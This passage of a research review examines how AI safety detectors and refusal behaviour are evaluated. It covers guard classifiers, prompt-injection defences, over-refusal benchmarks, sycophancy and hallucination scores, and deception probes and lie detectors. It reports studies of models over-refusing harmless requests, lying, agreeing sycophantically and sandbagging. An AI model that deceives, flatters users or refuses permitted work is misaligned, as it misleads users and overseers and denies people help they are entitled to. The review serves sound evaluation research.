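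Leaving the threshold at 0.5 avoided one mistake but also meant that nobody looked for a better setting. The three classifiers with full published results let through between 23% and 29% of harmful prompts. About two-thirds of the training corpus was harmless, so holding back a few hundred of those prompts for tuning would have been easy.

The same gap affects the choice of classifier. This table gives the average F1 over the seven categories on each of the three harmful-only sets, followed by the false positive rate on 600 harmless prompts, many of them chosen because they look harmful.

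| Classifier | Development set | Standard benchmark | Adversarial set | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.532 | 0.499 | 0.596 | 20.7% |
| Word and letter patterns | 0.494 | 0.529 | 0.533 | 25.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.525 | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.508 | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8% |

A different classifier scores best on each harmful-only set, and none of them is Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has the lowest false positive rate, at 3.8%. The best of these classifiers on the standard benchmark uses only word and letter patterns, and it flags 25.2% of harmless prompts. Most of the differences in F1 are within the margin of error, but the difference between these two false positive rates is not.

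### Harmless examples of the wrong kind

A tuning set with plenty of harmless prompts can still produce a bad threshold if those prompts differ from the ones the guard receives later. Google DeepMind's probes had to handle prompts of up to a million tokens. Training on such prompts was expensive, so the researchers trained most probes and set their thresholds on shorter text. They then tested the probes on long prompts that combined either ordinary coding requests or attacks with large amounts of computer code.

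| Probe design | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average over all tokens | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

A probe that scores a prompt by its highest-scoring tokens has more chances to exceed the threshold in a longer text, so a threshold that works on short prompts can be far too low for long ones. This probe would have had a perfect score on a test with only long attacks. A probe that averages over the whole prompt can miss a short harmful request, because hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code lower the average. It would have had a perfect score on a test with only harmless long prompts.

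Averaging over short stretches and taking the highest result worked much better, and Kramár and colleagues chose this design for further experiments. Training the averaging probe on long prompts also solved most of the problem, with 1.2% false alarms and 1.3% misses, but made training 22 times as expensive.

### Tests with too few harmless cases

Even with a fixed threshold, a guard model can look better than it is if most of the test prompts are harmful. Cruz Filho and colleagues report a precision of at least 0.986 for three classifiers and conclude that almost none of the text the classifiers block is harmless. But 91% of the prompts in that test were harmful, so blocking every prompt would have given a precision of 0.91. If only 1% of prompts were harmful, DistilBERT, one of the three classifiers, would have a precision of about 0.07 at the same error rates.

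Guards for agents face a similar problem in *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from transcripts of agents doing everyday tasks such as banking and booking travel. The unsafe transcripts contain failures that no attacker caused, such as sending a payment without confirming who should receive it. The researchers made the unsafe transcripts by inserting one to three of these failures into safe ones, so the safe transcripts are reasonably hard negatives.

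The main test has 400 unsafe transcripts and 136 safe ones. A rule that calls every transcript unsafe gets an accuracy of 400/536, or 0.75, and an F1 of 0.85. None of the six guard models beats it on either score. The table compares them, using shares of unsafe transcripts caught and safe transcripts passed that were calculated from the published scores. The last column shows what accuracy would be if the test had equal numbers of safe and unsafe transcripts.

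| Guard | Unsafe transcripts caught | Safe transcripts passed | Accuracy | F1 | Accuracy, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call everything unsafe | 100% | 0% | 0.746 | 0.855 | 0.500 |
| AgentDoG-Qwen-7B | 96% | 7% | 0.733 | 0.843 | 0.518 |
| AgentDoG-Llama-8B | 92% | 14% | 0.718 | 0.829 | 0.535 |
| ShieldAgent | 81% | 26% | 0.666 | 0.783 | 0.541 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 11% | 91% | 0.310 | 0.185 | 0.510 |
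| Qwen3Guard | 1% | 100% | 0.263 | 0.025 | 0.508 |
| ShieldGemma | under 1% | 100% | 0.256 | 0.005 | 0.502 |

AgentDoG-Qwen-7B and ShieldGemma have almost the same near-zero ability to tell safe transcripts from unsafe ones. AgentDoG-Qwen-7B is still nearly three times as accurate on the original test, because it labels nearly every transcript unsafe while ShieldGemma labels nearly every transcript safe.

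For the balanced test, Wang and colleagues combined the 136 safe transcripts with 136 unsafe ones drawn at random, and averaged the results over five draws. Accuracy on a balanced test equals balanced accuracy, the average of a guard's accuracy on safe transcripts and its accuracy on unsafe ones, so anyone who knows those two accuracies can get nearly the same figures without drawing samples.

They found that rankings stayed largely the same. This is broadly true of their preferred score, the average of the F1 for unsafe transcripts and the F1 for safe ones, but on accuracy the top three guards end up in reverse order. The rankings change more when the comparison includes general-purpose models. Qwen3-32B, a general model from Alibaba, caught only 33% of unsafe transcripts but passed 99% of safe ones. Its accuracy was far below AgentDoG-Qwen-7B's on the original test (0.50 to 0.73) but well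 above it on the balanced test (0.66 to 0.52).

Stronger general models did well on both tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an accuracy of 0.85 on the original test and 0.82 on the balanced one, so its accuracy depended little on the shortage of safe cases.

The guards' poor results don't show that they are bad at their usual work. Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma detect harmful content, and a payment to the wrong account contains none. The general models also had an advantage, because their instructions described the five kinds of failure to look for, while each guard used its own standard instructions. On a separate set of 60 transcripts reconstructed from real failures and normal runs, half of them safe, ShieldAgent tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for the best result, with an average F1 of about 0.78. That set is too small to be conclusive, but the result is a reason not to dismiss ShieldAgent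 based on the synthetic transcripts alone.

### Hard negatives and ordinary traffic

Kramár and colleagues measured false positive rates on both ordinary prompts and hard negatives. Their ordinary short prompts came largely from real use of Google's products, with personal information removed. For the hard negatives, security experts collected harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as one about how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. The researchers also created longer conversations about security that never turn malicious. The table shows the share of each type that the detectors flagged. AlphaEvolve, the Google system that designed one of the probes, improves programs by repeatedly rewriting them.

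| Detector | Ordinary short prompts | Short security questions | Security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 14.8% |

For every detector, the rate on short security questions is at least nine times the rate on ordinary prompts. Neither column alone says how often a guard would interrupt real users. That depends on how much of the harmless traffic is about security:

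overall false positive rate = (1 − *s*) × ordinary rate + *s* × security rate,

where *s* is the share of harmless prompts that are security questions. With *s* at 1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash would flag about 0.4% of harmless short prompts and the selected probe about 0.8%. With *s* at 20%, as might happen on a service for programmers, Flash would flag 3.1% and the probe 1.9%. The two are level when *s* is about 5%, so the better choice depends on who the users are.

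The figures for hard negatives are also less certain than those for ordinary traffic. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 149 short security questions and 61 conversations. If those were the sizes, the selected probe's 11.5% represents 7 of 61 conversations, and the true rate could be from about 5% to 22%.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic looked for less compute-intensive ways to detect jailbreaks that seek help with biological weapons. Their harmless test data also included difficult prompts, from OR-Bench, so they expected significantly higher false positive rates than in typical use.

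They replaced ordinary AUROC with a version that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

Harmless prompts even determine what a guard costs to run. Cunningham and colleagues tested systems in which a cheap detector screens every prompt and passes suspicious ones to an expensive classifier. They assumed that harmful prompts are a negligible share of real traffic, which gives

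total cost = cost of the cheap detector + *f* × cost of the expensive classifier,

where *f* is the share of harmless prompts that the cheap detector passes on. For example, if the detector costs 0.1% as much as the classifier and passes on 5% of harmless prompts, the system costs 5.1% as much as running the classifier on everything. In their tests, the best combinations cut the cost by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of performance. A developer with only harmful test prompts couldn't estimate *f*, and so couldn't estimate the cost.

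### What counts as a false alarm

Even a published false positive rate can be hard to interpret. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* audited six prompt-injection defences and found usable rates for three, each measured under different conditions. One system's rate ranged from 2.4% to 29.4%, depending on which language model it ran on. Another's was 0.9% at a strict threshold and 38.9% at a permissive one. Switching on all of the third system's protections gave a rate of 21.6% and reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 93.5% to 78.4%.

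The audit then examined CASCADE, a defence developed by the same team that can allow a request, block it or refer it to a person. In one configuration, it blocked or referred 178 of 1,521 harmless requests, a false positive rate of 11.7%. The rate falls to 1.5% if only the 23 blocked requests are counted. Recall changes even more, from 94.8% of malicious requests when referrals count as detections to 0.8% when only blocks do. Quoting the 94.8% alongside the 1.5% would be badly misleading, because only the first figure includes referrals, and CASCADE referred 68.5% of all requests.

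Adding a language model to review some of the referrals did not change the 11.7% and 94.8% figures. But the system blocked another 1,492 requests outright, 49 of them harmless, which raised the false positive rate for blocks alone to 4.7%.

The format of the harmless examples also affected the result. About two-thirds of the records consisted of a text inside one of five fixed templates that imitate a tool call, and the template alone was enough to identify whether a record was malicious or harmless. For the same harmless texts, the false positive rate was 3.2% with a template and 21.2% without one.

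## Refusal tests and other one-sided tests of behaviour

Chatbots also screen requests themselves by refusing some of them. Evaluators commonly test this by sending a model a list of harmful requests and reporting how many it refuses, or how many attacks succeed. A program that replied "Sorry, I can't help with that" to every message would get a perfect score on either measure. Refusing harmless requests never lowers the score, so a developer who trains a model to score well can make over-refusal much worse without noticing.

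### Training on harmful requests alone

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured how much worse it can get. They collected jailbreak prompts that sometimes worked on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. They then trained the model on its own safe replies to either the half of the prompts that had worked most often or a random half. For two further versions, they alternated the same jailbreaks with harmless prompts in a similar style, such as long role-plays with an innocent purpose.

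| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Jailbreak-style harmless prompts refused | Ordinary harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random jailbreaks | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest jailbreaks plus harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random jailbreaks plus harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

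The version trained on the hardest jailbreaks is the best of the five when tested only on attacks, but it also refuses about a third of ordinary harmless prompts. The same amount of training on ordinary harmless prompts raised refusals of jailbreak-style harmless prompts by only 10 percentage points, so most of the increase in unnecessary refusals came from the jailbreak data. Mixing in harmless prompts partly reversed this increase, but none of the trained versions returned to the original model's refusal rates.

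### XSTest and OR-Bench

XSTest has 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types. The types include words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games and the private details of fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues wrote one unsafe counterpart for each safe prompt in six of the types. In the other four, two safe prompts share a counterpart, so there are 200 unsafe prompts in total. Sorting the prompts by type shows which kinds of safe prompt a model wrongly refuses. In 2023, GPT-4 fully refused only 16 of the 250 safe prompts (6.4%), but 13 of those 16 concerned the privacy of fictional characters.

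Writing prompts by hand is slow, and newer models soon answered nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the work. Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote harmful requests in ten categories and rewrote each one as five prompts meant to be safe but look suspicious. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. The benchmark has 80,000 prompts judged safe, plus 600 harmful ones to catch models that answer everything. A hard subset contains the roughly 1,300 safe prompts that at least three of the strongest models of the time refused.

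The original scores are now out of date, but they varied widely between models. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the hard subset, while Llama-3.1-70B refused 3%. OpenAI cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate from 57% to 13% over successive releases, but the last of these refused only 62% of the harmful requests.

Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the 80,000 prompts that passed the vote could be harmful. That is up to 1,440 prompts, more than the whole hard subset contains. They chose the hard subset by taking prompts that several models refused, and because models tend to refuse harmful prompts, it probably includes many of the mislabelled ones. A model may therefore be right to refuse a few per cent of the hard subset, and zero refusals isn't necessarily the right target.

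### Matching each harmful request with a harmless one

Other benchmarks control the topic more tightly. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) published 500 expert-written attack prompts in *FORTRESS*, about subjects such as chemical weapons, terrorism and fraud. Each is paired with a harmless prompt on a similar topic, which might ask for the history of a crime instead of a plan to repeat it. A model gets a risk score from 0 to 100 for the harmful detail in its answers to the attacks, and an over-refusal score for the share of harmless prompts it refuses.

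Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard publishes a risk score and the share of harmless prompts each model refuses, but ranks models by risk alone. Among models from 2024 and 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 13.0, but refused 21% of the harmless prompts. Claude Opus 4, run with extended reasoning, had a risk score of 24.8 and refused 1.9%. DeepSeek R1 refused only 0.5% and had a risk score of 74.4.

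The scoring also has a loophole for companies whose filters block some prompts before the model answers. A blocked attack gets a risk score of zero, and a blocked harmless prompt doesn't count as a refusal. A company that blocked every prompt would therefore get a perfect score on both measures.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 groups of three prompts. Each group describes one protein-design task with three targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one from a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls. In tests of 19 models in May 2026, refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

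The models were compared using Youden's J, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A model that refuses everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a model that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the best J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and the model was no better than they were at detecting the high-risk requests.

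J is only as reliable as the labels, though, which here come from official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins. One high-risk prompt asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could be the first step towards an antidote. A model that helps loses points even if helping was the right response.

### Results from 2026

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran six commercial models on several of these sets in August 2026. One set, JailbreakBench, has a harmful and a harmless half on matching topics. Jordan counted a reply as a refusal only if two judge models agreed that it was one.

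| Model | XSTest, safe prompts | OR-Bench, hard subset | FalseReject | JailbreakBench, harmless | JailbreakBench, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 4.0% | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, with blocked prompts | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 8.0% | 89.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 9.0% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 5.0% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 9.0% | 91.8% |
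| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 10.0% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 3.0% | 82.5% |

XSTest no longer separates these models, since each refused less than 3% of its safe prompts. On FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts, their refusal rates range from 15% to 45%.

The choice of harmless prompts can reverse the ranking of models. If a model's score is its refusal rate on JailbreakBench's harmful half minus its refusal rate on the harmless half, Haiku 4.5 comes first and Gemini 3 Flash fifth, counting blocked prompts for Opus 5. With OR-Bench's hard subset as the harmless prompts, Gemini 3 Flash comes first and Haiku 4.5 fifth. Even small changes in wording can affect refusal rates. *The Safety Operator* (2026), which adds 200 new pairs to JailbreakBench, reports that models almost never refuse harmless prompts that mention a protective purpose, such as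 preventing an attack. Its pairs leave out such wording, and models refuse about 18% to 20% of their harmless prompts.

The two rows for Opus 5 differ because Anthropic's filter stopped some prompts before the model could reply. On OR-Bench's hard subset, the filter blocked nearly three-quarters of the harmless requests that went unanswered. Users get no answer whether the filter blocks the prompt or the model refuses it, so a test of the product should count both. In the harmful column, a reply that isn't a refusal may still contain nothing dangerous.

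Newer models on the FORTRESS leaderboard include GPT-6.2 Astra, with a risk score of 13.4, Claude Fable 5.2, with 15.6, and Gemini 4 Argon, with 19.5. Scale AI lists these scores without over-refusal scores, so a reader can't tell whether a low risk score comes from good judgement or from a tendency to refuse or block anything on these subjects.

### Whether safety requires over-refusal

Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing safe ones, close to the 0.84 in *SSP-Bench*. But *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no relationship between refusing safe prompts and giving unsafe answers to harmful ones, with a correlation of −0.03 across 21 open models.

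| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Cui and colleagues count refusals, while Al Hasan and Biswas also give credit for safe answers to harmful prompts that aren't refusals. Several of their models almost never gave unsafe answers, which leaves little variation to correlate with. With only 21 models, the true correlation could also be between about −0.46 and 0.41, so their statement that a refusal rate gives "essentially no information" about harmful compliance is too strong. Individual models are better evidence. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, so a model can be safe without over-refusing. Airavata, a model for Hindi, did badly on both.

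### How models learn to refuse the wrong things

Röttger and colleagues suggested in 2023 that models over-refuse because of lexical overfitting, meaning that they react to particular words. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace this to safety training. One of their training prompts asks how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. The model learns to refuse it, but nothing in the example shows that the problem is the theft rather than the filing cabinet, the office or the request for step-by-step instructions. Any of these harmless details can become what the researchers call a refusal trigger.

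They tested the idea by having GPT-4o strip the harmful part from each training prompt, so that the filing-cabinet request became one about retrieving documents legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety restrictions refused 3.6% of these harmless prompts before training and 100% after training on harmful prompts alone. The trained model also refused 96% of loose paraphrases that shared little with the originals, so it may have learned to refuse nearly everything.

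A second run, which gave general harmless prompts 80% of the weight in training, is better evidence for triggers. The model refused 71% of the stripped prompts but only 45% of the loose paraphrases, as expected if refusals depend on resemblance to the harmful training data.

The researchers then used 248 harmless prompts based on the triggers as training data, instead of about 22,000 general ones from the Alpaca dataset.

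| Harmless training data | School mathematics refused | OR-Bench, hard subset refused | JailbreakBench, harmless refused | JailbreakBench, attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0% | 17% | 10% | 80% |
| 22,000 general prompts | 96% | 99.9% | 96% | 0% |
| 248 prompts based on triggers | 1% | 59% | 56% | 3% |

The model that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems would score best on JailbreakBench's harmful half alone. The trigger-based prompts fixed the mathematics refusals with about a ninetieth of the data, but the model still refused more than half of the harmless prompts on sensitive topics. The exact rates are uncertain because Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. When Jordan compared a similar method with the judge models, the phrase-based method gave GPT-5 mini an overall refusal rate of 32.8% instead of 20.9%, and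 Opus 5 a rate of 7.0% instead of 11.5%. Errors of that size wouldn't explain a gap between 96% and 1%.

The wording of the training answers matters too. A typical safe answer begins with a stock apology and then explains what is wrong with the request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained several copies of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests, varying only the form of the answers to the harmful requests. The table shows how often each copy then complied with new requests.

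| Training answers to harmful requests | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (safe) | OKTest (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement and reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Refusal statement only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

Removing the apology raised compliance with XSTest's safe prompts from 39% to 71%. AdvBench alone would have shown no difference between the two copies of the model. Moving the apology to the end of the answer raised compliance to 60%. A stock apology fits any request, so a model can learn to produce it in response to a few alarming words. But to explain why counterfeiting is illegal, the model has to work out that the request is about counterfeiting.

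The change made the models slightly less safe. Compliance with MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6%, and in Mistral-7B from 0% to 6%. But on four sets of jailbreak-style attacks, the models trained only on reasons complied no more often on average than those trained on the full answers. This study and the work on triggers used small open models, so neither shows how much of the over-refusal in commercial chatbots has the same cause.

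### The case for harmful-only tests

Tests that use only harmful prompts are still appropriate for some questions, such as whether any known attack can extract instructions for a nerve agent. Answering that question requires many strong attacks, and harmless prompts add nothing. A model that refuses everything is safe from this kind of misuse, so its perfect score is accurate. Complying with a harmful request is also far more serious here than refusing a harmless one, because one successful attack could kill people, while most mistaken refusals waste a few minutes of a user's time.

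But unequal harms are a reason to weight the errors differently, and a developer can't do that without measuring both. Suppose one successful attack is as bad as *w* refusals of harmless prompts, and a test has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. As with a guard's threshold, the best version is the one with the lowest weighted sum of the two error rates, here *w* × share of attacks that succeed + share of harmless prompts refused. Applied to the five models from Gupta and colleagues, with jailbreak-style harmless prompts, this gives:

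| Value of *w* | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 2.1 | Original model |
| 2.1 to 6.8 | Random jailbreaks plus harmless prompts |
| 6.8 to 10 | Hardest jailbreaks plus harmless prompts |
| Above 10 | Refuse everything |

The version trained only on the hardest jailbreaks performs best against attacks, but it is never the best choice here. If the harmless prompts are ordinary ones, it is the best choice when *w* is between about 6 and 32. Its value therefore depends on how serious the harm is and what harmless users ask, and the attack success rate measures neither. Harmless requests also far outnumber attacks in real use, so over-refusal matters more.

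Developers can keep a test set of only harmful requests unchanged if they publish its result next to a separate over-refusal rate. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) does this, testing models on two harmful sets and five harmless ones to distinguish better refusal of harmful requests from a general rise in refusals.

### Sycophancy and unanswered questions

Tests of other behaviour can have the same flaw. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In a simple test, the model answers a question correctly, the user objects, and evaluators count how often the model gives in. If the user is always wrong, a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score.

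Suppose model A keeps its answer in 95 of 100 conversations where the user is wrong, and model B does so in 85. In another 100 conversations, where the user correctly points out a mistake, A accepts 20 of the corrections and B accepts 80. A scores higher on the first test only because it rarely changes its answer, whether or not the user is right. Averaging the two rates puts B ahead by 82.5% to 57.5%.

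In SycEval, a benchmark that Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues published in 2025, a simulated user argues for a wrong answer when the model was right and for the right answer when the model was wrong. The benchmark counts a changed answer in either case as sycophancy but reports the two rates separately. The separate rates are more useful than the total, since a model that accepts a valid correction is usually doing what its user wants.

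Hallucination rates, which measure how often a model states something false, have a similar weakness. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question never states anything false. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from 2024, deals with this by sorting replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. One of its summary scores is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among those the model attempted. This simplifies to

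score = 2 × correct / (attempted + all questions).

A model that attempts 20 of 100 questions and gets 18 right makes only two false statements but scores 0.30. A model that attempts 90 and gets 70 right makes 20 false statements and scores 0.74. A model that never answers scores zero.

This score has the same form as F1, so it also rewards guessing. The model with 0.74 would raise its score by answering any question on which it is more than 37% sure, because the break-even point is half the current score. A developer who considers false statements more serious can give one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and minus *k* for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right exceeds *k* / (1 + *k*), which is 50% for *k* = 1 and 75% for *k* = 3. A model that never answers still scores zero under this rule, but so does one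 whose wrong answers cancel out its right ones, so the share of correct answers has to appear beside the score.

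## Deception probes and lie detectors

SimpleQA scores every wrong answer the same way, whether the model was mistaken or stated something it "knew" to be false. A lie detector has to distinguish the two. Most research defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues count a model as believing something to the extent that assuming so predicts its behaviour. Lies are hard to detect because an honest answer and a good lie can have exactly the same wording.

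### How a deception probe works

A probe tries to get around this by reading the model's activations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained theirs with a recipe that other researchers had developed:

1. Take about 200 simple statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Present each statement as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
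3. Record the activations at one layer of the model for each token of the reply. Leave out the last five tokens, so that the probe can't rely on whether the finished statement is true, and average the rest.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which instruction the model had received.

The result is a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*. For a new reply with average activations *a*, the probe's score is

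probability of deception = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*a* + *b*)).

Each deceptive example has an honest counterpart with the same words, so the training set is balanced and the honest examples are hard to distinguish from the deceptive ones. But the honest examples are all short factual statements, so the training data includes no honest recipes, apologies or short stories.

Natarajan and colleagues tested the probe on ten datasets of replies that the model, Gemma 2 9B, wrote itself. The average AUROC was 0.689. The probe scored 0.984 on a dataset where the model was explicitly told to lie, but 0.374 on part of MASK, a benchmark in which a model is asked for a fact in a neutral setting and then pressured to say something else. An AUROC of 0.374 is worse than guessing, because a randomly chosen honest answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen lie about 63% of the time.

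Probes trained and tested on different examples from the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore differ between honest and deceptive replies within each dataset, but the difference may come more from how the dataset was built than from lying.

The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC among 2,000 probes, while the choice of training statements explained 2.5%. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset after seeing the test results raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should match probes to the kind of deception they are worried about. That is sensible, but to check that the match had worked, a developer would need labelled examples of that kind of deception and of honest behaviour in the same setting.

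### Which honest texts to test on

As with other detectors, a probe's false positive rate depends on the negatives used to test it. The table lists four kinds of honest text and what a false alarm on each would suggest.

| Honest text | Example | The probe may be responding to |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | A recipe for lentil soup | Anything unlike its training statements |
| Honest talk about deception | An accurate history of a famous fraud | The topic |
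| Role-play | A villain's lines in a story the user asked for | Fiction |
| Honest answers under pressure | A sales assistant that admits a defect despite orders to sell | The reason to lie |

The most informative negative examples are honest answers given under pressure, because many test sets produce their lies by applying pressure. A probe that detects only threats and incentives in the prompt would correctly classify 100 lies told under pressure and 100 ordinary chats. If honest answers given under the same pressure replaced the chats, the probe would wrongly flag all 100 as lies.

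Natarajan and colleagues describe several mistakes of this sort by early deception probes. For example, one probe caught concealed insider trading well but sometimes flagged completely honest replies. In a 2025 follow-up study, Parrack and colleagues found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. Levy had earlier concluded that one family of probes distinguished recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction, more than it distinguished honesty from lying. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also found that harmless habits of speech could set off deception probes in models that were hiding nothing.

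### Why honest labels are uncertain

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt the labels on honest answers as well as deceptive ones. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Much apparent deception is simpler. If developers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, it may have no aim of misleading her and may only have learned a reflex, like an opossum that plays dead around predators.

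Role-play makes labelling even harder. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must reassure the president after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with an in-character denial that described the agent's posture and gaze. Under MASK's labelling rule, this reply is a lie because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. But the model may have been writing fiction, and a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue isn't lying to the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer, but it rarely did so for prompts from real applications. The question itself may have made Gemini consider whether the scene was artificial, so its answers don't show whether it considered this during the role-play.

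Whether lies told in character count as deception can change which detector scores better. Suppose a test has 50 sincere lies, 50 lies told in character and 100 plainly honest answers. Detector A flags all 100 lies, and detector B flags only the sincere ones. If lies told in character count as deception, A has 100% recall and B has 50%, with no false positives for either. If they count as honest, both have 100% recall, but A has a false positive rate of 50/150, or 33%.

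A prompt can also change what a model believes. Researchers often ask a model a question in a neutral setting, ask it again in a different one, and call the second answer a lie if it contradicts the first. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Alibaba's Qwen. It then said that it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect, and with MASK's characters, telling it that it could stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. Smith and colleagues conclude that stating that it was Qwen probably changed the model's belief about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake and should be labeled as a negative example.

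### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues examine five ways to get better labels and consider all of them useful but insufficient.

| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detect statements the model believes false, whatever its intent | Examples are easier to produce | Role-play and changed beliefs still blur the labels |
| Use the model's written reasoning to label its answers | A stated plan to deceive is clear evidence | Lies without a written plan count as honest |
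| Train a model to hold a known belief and lie about it | Researchers choose what the model conceals | They still have to check that it holds the belief |
| Study deception in realistic tasks | Actions can contradict words | Behaviour has many other possible explanations |
| Train on simple lies and hope the detector generalises | It may work | Without examples of strategic deception, nobody can test it |

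Labels based on written reasoning show how errors in the honest class distort results. Suppose a share *m* of the answers labelled honest are really lies that the model didn't plan in writing. If the detector has a true positive rate *t* and a false positive rate *f*, the false positive rate that researchers measure is

(1 − *m*) × *f* + *m* × *t*.

If *m* is 5%, *t* is 90% and *f* is 1%, the measured false alarm rate is about 5.5%. This is more than five times the true rate, because the detector catches lies that were mislabelled as honest, and these count as false alarms. A worse detector that recognises only openly planned lies would look better on the same test.

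Smith and colleagues claim that a developer couldn't currently demonstrate that a detector works on strategic deception, and so would find it hard to justify a costly step, such as pausing a deployment, on the detector's output alone. They don't claim that detectors fail. Their argument seems right for strategic deception, but demonstrating success is less of an obstacle for narrower targets, such as whether a model's reply contradicts a tool result it has just received.

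### Lies of a new kind

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published in August 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and in its fellows programme, is an unusually large test of whether lie detection generalises. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier detectors had failed because they learned from text written by people or other systems, so they collected lies from the models themselves in 12 settings. Some models denied abilities they had shown elsewhere, some agreed with a user's mistake, and some gave false reasons for an answer. The dataset has about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

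Their detectors were fine-tuned language models rather than probes. Each took a conversation that ended with a question such as "Did you lie?" and output yes or no. The researchers trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 on half the types of lie and tested them on the other half, using equal numbers of lies and truthful answers.

The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking the model without any extra training. Neither more training nor training on a wider mixture of lies closed the gap.

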